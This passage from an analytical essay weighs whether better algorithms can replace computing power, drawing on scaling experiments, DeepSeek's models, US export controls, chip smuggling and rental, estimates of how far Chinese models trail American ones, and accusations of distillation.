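Even if V3 was exactly on trend, the trend could support the algorithm-driven view. Ho and colleagues find that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, and that better methods would supply about 0.3 units of that if compute were held fixed. If so, freezing compute would slow progress by a little less than half. But their calculation assumes that a new method saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs.

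Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption with two kinds of experiment. In the first, they replaced the modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. A better way of normalising signals inside the network cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) by 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made almost no difference.

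The combined saving is smaller than the product of these savings. The individual results implied that replacing four components at once would make the transformer 3.55 times less efficient, but it became only 1.33 times less efficient. Components designed to work together can perform badly when only one of them is out of date, so testing them one at a time exaggerates their importance.

In the second kind of experiment, the team trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see how efficiency changed with scale. For each design, the part of the prediction error that training can remove followed a power law:

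removable error = A × (training compute)<sup>−a</sup>

The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for one with older components and 0.067 for the older LSTM design. The first two are almost the same, so the newer components save about the same fraction of compute at any scale. The LSTM's exponent is smaller, so it falls further behind as compute grows. Setting the errors of the modern transformer and the LSTM equal shows that the transformer's advantage is proportional to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067 / 0.093, or 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the advantage. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high error level to 29-fold at a lower one that took more compute to reach.

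Another scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that size and text should grow together, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. For 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens under the 2020 rule, and about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens under the 2022 rule. The 2020 rule was nearly right for small models but became more wasteful as compute grew.

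The team then extended these results to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Source of the gain since the LSTM | Estimated factor | Grows with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Change from LSTM to transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | Yes |
| Newer components and mixture of experts | 2.6 | No |
| Total | About 3,360 | |

The total efficiency gain works out to a factor of 2.1 a year between 2012 and 2023, compared with 2.8 in the older estimate. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the gain over the same period could be as small as 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. A laboratory that never increased its compute would have missed most of the progress.

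The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline, and growth in compute alone can make it high. If developers trained modern mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year but never changed the design, the models' efficiency would appear to rise by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM gets relatively worse at larger scales. Compared with an ordinary transformer, their efficiency advantage would stay at about twofold.

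### How far the extrapolation holds

The final experiments took only three days on eight older Nvidia chips, and extrapolating to full-sized training runs greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't keep that result fixed, it ranged from 17 to over 2 million. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the paper's evidence is stronger for its claim about what drove progress than for its figure of 3,360.

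The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The calculation for Chinchilla scaling assumes that developers followed the old rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models. The analysis also stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

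The largest factor the team did not test is probably data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares the effect of better model designs with that of better training text. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, and the data ranged from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens to a much larger and more carefully filtered one from 2025. Taken at face value, the result means that most of the progress in pre-training came from data.

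GPT-2 and V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency rose tenfold each year, V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. This puzzles Epoch AI because the differences in architecture seem far too small to produce such a gain. Better data would help explain it. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods.

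In September 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, only about 15 per cent more than V3. It scored 65.9 on the index in MIRI's analysis, while R1 apparently scored between 40 and 45. These compute estimates mostly leave out reinforcement learning and other later training, which may have grown a lot. Still, a gain of that size with so little extra pre-training is better evidence for the algorithm-driven view than V3's original cost.

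Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the findings on scale as only weak evidence that past rates of algorithmic progress are a bad guide to future ones. Gundlach and colleagues go further and suggest that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

V3 used less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, but the research on scale suggests that it still used a lot. It used about 250 times as much as the typical 2023 model in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, enough for DeepSeek to benefit from nearly all the known methods that work best at large scale. V3's result is therefore weak evidence about what a laboratory could achieve with a hundredth of that compute, where the two views differ most.

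## Whether chip shortages held Chinese labs back

R1 appeared too early to show whether a chip shortage would hold Chinese labs back. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s while the sale was legal, and DeepSeek needed less than 2 per cent of that number to train V3. DeepSeek could also rent chips from Chinese and foreign cloud companies, since the rules did not restrict renting, as Heim and Huang point out.

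The effect of chip shortages on Chinese labs could not be properly tested until the labs had too few old chips for a new generation of models. Relevant evidence has accumulated since mid-2025, although much of it comes from anonymous sources.

### Liang's fourfold disadvantage

In mid-2024 Liang Wenfeng estimated that Chinese labs needed four times the computing power to get the same result, because their methods and use of data were less efficient. A lab that also had only a quarter of an American rival's chips would have had a sixteenth of the rival's effective compute.

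The estimate soon looked out of date, at least in comparison with Meta, because V3 was far more efficient than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It is less clear whether DeepSeek had also caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic, because their training compute is secret.

Liang called the shortage of hardware DeepSeek's real problem but gave no figure for it. He said in the same interview that the company had no plans to raise money soon, so he had little reason to exaggerate.

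### Legal chips after January 2025

In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers had already bought about 1.5 million. These amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. This measure understates the H20's value for running models, where memory bandwidth matters more.

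Washington lifted the restriction in July. China then limited H20 imports itself, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and sales did not resume. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the American licensing decision that reopened a route for H200 sales in January 2026. The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. According to an analysis in the Hindustan Times, China has in effect blocked these imports also, to make companies use domestic chips. Many H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, and the Chinese government could still let them in.

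By 2026, Chinese laboratories were short of chips partly because of their own government. This makes it harder to judge the American controls. It matters less for whether algorithms can replace computing power, because laboratories have to work with fewer chips whatever the cause of the shortage.

### R2, V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek never released a model called R2. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept the Ascends for running the model, and missed a launch planned for May. The newspaper's sources also blamed slow data labelling for the delay, and The Information had earlier reported that Liang was dissatisfied with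 the model's performance. DeepSeek had not announced a release date.

If the report is right, even engineers as good as DeepSeek's could not work around unsuitable training hardware within a few months. But DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips, so R2 is better evidence about the state of Huawei's chips in early 2025 than about the effect of too little computing power overall.

In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models. It attributed this to less training compute and planned to correct it with more pre-training. R1 had shown the same weakness.

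V3.2 nevertheless reasoned much better than R1, with only slightly more pre-training. Part of the improvement came from post-training, on which DeepSeek spent more than a tenth as much as on pre-training, a much larger share than for R1. A shortage of chips seems to have limited the knowledge of DeepSeek's models more than their reasoning.

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said a shortage of high-end computing capacity limited the larger version's throughput. It expected to cut that version's price once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume later that year. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had similar trouble serving customers. It suspended new subscriptions shortly after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal. In mid-November DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, reportedly to free chips for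 training.

Heim and Huang had expected such difficulties, but they noted that sudden demand had disrupted services even at companies with far more chips, so rationing by itself is weak evidence. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba gave more direct evidence. They told the Wall Street Journal that research, and especially the release of new models, had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of computing shortages. They did not say how much of the delay the shortages caused.

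### Training on Huawei chips

Running a finished model on Chinese chips is much easier than training one on them. Small groups of chips can answer different users independently. In pre-training, thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step for weeks, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up all the others. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes China's computing power as scattered among many developers and prone to defects, both of which make large training runs harder.

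The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that DeepSeek already serves its V4.1-Flash model to large numbers of users on Ascend 950 chips. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that the Shenzhen government also claims success with post-training, on 1,000 of the older Ascend 910C chips. But post-training starts from a model that someone has already pre-trained, usually at much greater expense.

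DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a report of 3 November 2026 in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited several industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that the chip is the Ascend 950 and that training is likely in 2027. Later in November, the Wall Street Journal's sources said that DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascend chips. Both accounts could be true if the work so far consists of smaller preparatory runs.

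DeepSeek and Huawei have prepared for this together. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026), drawing on The Information, reports that Huawei engineers work in DeepSeek's offices and use its suggestions in designing new chips. DeepSeek has also published software that handles calculations and communication on Huawei's Ascend 950. The communication results come from a hand-tuned experimental setup, and tests of separate components do not show how well a full training run would work.

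DonanımHaber's *DeepSeek, Huawei'nin yeni yapay zekâ çiplerini tasarlamasına yardımcı oluyor* cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a single data centre. Even if each chip were only half as fast as an H800 at arithmetic, they would have about 40 times the capacity of the cluster that trained V3. If DeepSeek trains a strong V5 on anything like that scale, it will have found another source of computing power rather than a way to do without it.

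Huawei may be unable to supply many such clusters. It planned to make around 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that Huawei would make 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output below 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and says the share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM3, a type of memory that Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

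The bank UBS nevertheless expects Chinese manufacturers to supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. The two forecasts are compatible because, if imports stopped, Chinese manufacturers' share of the market would rise even with little extra production.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese laboratories have had much more computing power than legal sales to China would suggest. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. ChinaTalk estimates a larger share for remote access and a smaller one for smuggling.

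| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China's models and users need and also arrived at 2.8 million. Its author warns that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts.

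Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The Institute for Progress puts the share at a fifth, but its total includes chips abroad, which Epoch AI's leaves out. If Epoch AI's smuggling figure replaces the one in the table, the smuggled share of the total including chips abroad is 22 per cent, so the two organisations roughly agree.

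Epoch AI started its estimate with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It subtracted some for false allegations and added many more for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all diversion is detected. A separate estimate used the number of illegal-chip dealers in China and the size of their sales. Combining the two gave a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

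Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, but in the indictment they explicitly claim only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the other case, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may not have gone to China. Most of the allegations behind Epoch AI's count have not been proven in court.

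DeepSeek has also been accused of using smuggled chips. In January 2025 Amodei thought it very likely that some of its chips were smuggled. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100. Nvidia called this far-fetched and said it had seen no evidence of it, but would investigate any tips. Industry sources told The Wall Street Journal that China had built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but that these fell far short of what AI developers needed for training.

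Smuggling probably mattered less when DeepSeek built V3. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

Renting chips abroad, by contrast, was generally legal. A bill to restrict it passed the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate, and the House later passed a revised version, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese laboratories have reportedly trained models in places such as Malaysia and Indonesia. ChinaTalk had earlier doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips abroad for large-scale training, citing the delay in sending data between China and the data centres. That seems mistaken, because chips in a training run exchange data mainly with one another.

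Strong Chinese models from 2025 and 2026 are therefore poor evidence that algorithms can replace chips, because the labs that built them may have got around the export controls. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggling and remote access together provided over two-fifths of the supply.

### The American rule on overseas data centres

The US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips in November 2026, after revelations about ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*.

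This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 760

V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, so 760 chips of the same speed could have trained it in about five months. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to build a model like V3, but probably not enough to train a competitive flagship model in 2027.

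Companies cannot easily avoid the rule by splitting up an order, because data centres that share work are counted together. Access through an intermediary also counts. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access that others use to train models for Chinese companies. It also applies to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later uses them this way.

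Companies that already provided such access have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and officials will decide case by case. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

### Delays reported since the rule

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November, describes delays at two companies. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but missed the date. A source said the rule could postpone the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot had released a major model every six months, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A source thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, might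 not appear until around the middle of 2027.

The rule can hardly have caused Z.ai to miss its November date, because the rule had barely taken effect and existing providers could continue for another 90 days. One source partly blamed the delay on the American companies' measures against distillation. Moonshot's longer interval was a forecast that assumed the company would lose all its overseas computing power, but Moonshot was already looking for more in Europe.

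The rule quickly had other effects. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries the rule covered. Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down. His statement is stronger evidence than an anonymous one, although new American rules are also a convenient explanation for a company whose models are late.

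Some companies are trying to make do with the chips available to them. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company is training the next generation of its Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm the claim, it will be some evidence that algorithms drive progress, though the number of parameters alone does not show how much computing power the training took.

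### Scarcity as a source of efficiency

A chip shortage could both slow a lab down and make it more efficient. Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told a congressional committee that China focused on efficient models partly because it had limited access to computing power and capital. V3's four-node limit was at least partly a workaround for the export controls.

Amodei rejected this explanation for DeepSeek in a January 2025 essay. He wrote that the company was not much shorter of resources than American AI companies and that export controls were not the main cause of its innovations, which he credited to its talented engineers. His argument depends on a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, which the company has never confirmed. Amodei also supports export controls, which gives him a reason to deny that they strengthen Chinese companies. Heim and Huang make a related argument that DeepSeek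 may have needed many chips to learn how to use few. Their argument does not depend on the exact number.

Amodei probably underestimates how much scarcity influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on. But there is little evidence that scarcity made the company progress faster overall. Liang wanted more chips, and the engineers interviewed in 2026 said shortages had slowed their research. Settling the question would require knowing what the same team would have achieved with more chips.

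### What each view predicts for 2027

Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, expects the rule to affect companies unequally. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres. Other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips, and Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei. These differences allow a comparison between Chinese companies that face the same competition and have access to much of the same published research.

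| Observation in 2027 | If computing power sets the pace | If algorithms can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's next flagship | Arrives around mid-2027 or later if it loses its overseas chips | Arrives only slightly late |
| Companies that relied on overseas chips | Fall behind Chinese rivals with chips at home | Keep up with them |
| DeepSeek's V5 | Strong only if DeepSeek gets a very large cluster | Strong even with a modest one |
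| Distance from the best American models | Grows | Stays about the same or shrinks |

Chan told VOA that he expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term, but that domestic chips could make Chinese AI less vulnerable later. Triolo thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can stay reliable throughout long training runs.

The comparison will be imperfect because Chinese labs may still get more chips. American officials may grant licences, Chinese companies may rent chips through firms with no obvious ties to China, and Beijing may release the H200s in Hong Kong. If any of these happens on a large scale, Chinese models could keep pace without better algorithms.

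Measures against distillation could also slow Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai at the same time as the chip rule, but Chan suggests a way to separate the two causes. Distillation mainly helps with post-training, so restricting it should first affect the smaller updates between major releases. A chip shortage should mainly affect the long pre-training runs behind new flagship models. If Moonshot's minor updates continued on schedule while Kimi K4 was many months late, chips would be the more likely explanation.

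## How far Chinese models trailed, and why they could follow

Chinese labs had less computing power than their American rivals throughout 2025 and 2026, yet their best models usually matched American ones within a year. The lag is the time between a frontier model and the first model from a following group that matches it. Estimates range from two to 14 months, mainly because researchers use different tests and definitions of a match.

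### What counts as a match

Amodei described V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older, based on training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024. By release dates, V3 came six months after Sonnet. In *Anthropic CEO*, a post on the website Hugging Face, a critic objected that the Sonnet Amodei considered better at coding was the improved version of October 2024. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives the June version 130 points and the October version 134. A later edition of the index gives V3 133 points, with a range of 130 to 138. V3 may therefore have trailed by six months or by only two.

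R1 came out four months after OpenAI announced o1, and less than two months after the December version of o1 that DeepSeek compared it with. These gaps are a poor measure of how far apart the labs were, because a company may finish a model long before announcing it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that OpenAI probably did this with o1, and repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement.

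Companies release new models only every few weeks or months, so a follower's model rarely matches a frontier model's score exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to deal with this. Counting from the last frontier model that the follower beat overestimates the lag, and counting from the first one that beat the follower underestimates it. The third way is to fit smooth lines to both groups' scores. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, just above the eight-month-old GPT-5 and below Google's five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro. A straight line between the two American models gives a lag of about seven months.

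Epoch AI uses a more generous rule to compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the best model overall was not clearly better. It counts two models as matched if the open one scores higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-estimates. By this rule, open models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The average lag would have been six months if a match had required the open model to have a higher central score. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

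The choice of test matters too, as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 shows. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

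| Evaluator and test | American model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

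The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model can therefore be four months behind at short tasks and nearly seven months behind at combining them. AISI is less confident in the longer figure because it ran fewer tests of this kind.

### Chinese models and open models

People often use the lag of open models to estimate the Chinese lag, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open. The two groups are not identical, since Meta's Llama models were open but American, and Alibaba, a Chinese company, keeps its best models closed.

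Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. Over roughly the same period, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Part of the difference arises because the Chinese comparison used a stricter rule, counting models as equal only if their scores were within one point. Chinese labs also started slowly, and none surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release, while the average for open models could include Meta's models during that time.

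The increase from three months to four in 2026 is too small to show that open models were falling behind, since the choice of rule alone can add two months.

### Public benchmarks and wider ability

DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro, its April 2026 model, put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model i has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task j has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance of success is

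p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

CAISI estimates the ability scores that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five subjects. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds.

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
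| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (translating programs, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro was close to or ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, but 14 to 17 points behind on the last three tests. Developers can train towards well-known benchmarks, which would explain the weaker results on the two tests they could not see. This explains the hacking result less well, because those challenges are public. V4 Pro was probably weaker at some kinds of work, as well as better prepared for well-known benchmarks.

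*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private benchmarks and similarly concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testing open models through outside hosting companies may produce scores that are too low. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro itself, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond.

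CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issues the chip rules, so it is not neutral. In September 2025 CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek with a statement by the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates". The evaluation compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with American models including GPT-5. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test and solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks. The results for the original R1 are weak evidence of its lag at release, because GPT-5 came out almost seven months later. For V4 Pro, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes cherry-picking less of a concern. But another reasonable weighting, with more mathematics and less hacking, would have given a shorter lag.

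How far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed American models depended on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the website Arena's tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 was far behind in hacking. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test with 41 browser vulnerabilities, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, which the American models managed 20 times on average. Neither the coding result nor the hacking result measures K3's general lag.

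Estimates from the autumn are mostly at the longer end of the range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months on cyber tasks, and a September test on photographs of furniture assembly in which open models trailed by about seven months. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 for the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It suggested that the lag could grow to nine months if American companies restricted distillation. The article also treats Epoch AI's cyber result as a measure of general ability.

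### How a lab with less compute keeps up

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers three ways a lab could make up a tenfold disadvantage: finding better methods, copying other labs' methods, and learning from other labs' models. Each can narrow the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

The leading labs are probably more likely to find better methods, because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI also points out that reasoning models and most other major innovations came from companies with plenty of compute. A lab with little compute has a stronger reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, but Epoch AI doubts that this outweighs the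 leaders' advantages.

Copying an advance is easier than making it first, because researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to each other, and sometimes they only need to know that something can be done. Before Google DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein structures, a small academic team had built a rival from a broad description of the design. Within seven months, the team's program scored 80 per cent on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, while using about half the training compute.

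Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference. Leaders copy too, especially from labs that publish as much as DeepSeek does, and researchers move in both directions. Hiring seems particularly unlikely to explain DeepSeek's success, since most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there and DeepSeek's team was educated almost entirely in China. Copying also takes time, because even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept advancing.

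Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, but not tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open American model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a factor of six in this case.

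Much larger savings are possible in narrow subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 93 per cent on the mathematics test MATH, close to R1's 97. It scored only 49 per cent on GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored 72. A lab that relies on distillation could therefore look closer to the frontier on a few benchmarks than it is in general.

R1 may have caught up with o1 using a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. GPT-4o came out seven months before V3. If efficiency improves 2.8 to 6 times a year, normal progress over those seven months would account for a factor of two to three. The remaining factor of three to five could come from DeepSeek's own methods, from imitation or from errors in the guess.

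### The evidence of distillation

In the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that OpenAI's models had influenced V3 indirectly, because some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by those models. It said it had not added such answers deliberately. Outsiders cannot check this without the training data. But the success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that DeepSeek's method did not need such answers, and o1's reasoning would have been hard to collect because OpenAI kept the model's chain of thought secret.

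By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of deliberate, large-scale copying by training on outputs from its model Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange had 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train its smaller models on R1's answers. That would be less than 1 per cent of V3's pre-training text, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this amount could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

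In September 2026 Anthropic said it had detected and stopped further unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot, according to VOA. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

Moonshot denied that K3's improvements came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. This leaves open whether anyone at the company collected outputs from American models. Tom's Hardware reports that several other leading Chinese labs also dispute that distillation explains their progress.

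Anthropic and OpenAI can see how customers use their services, so they are well placed to detect mass copying. But they compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect their evidence. Even if all the accusations are true, they show only that Chinese labs collected outputs from the two companies' models. The effect on the Chinese labs' own models still has to be estimated.

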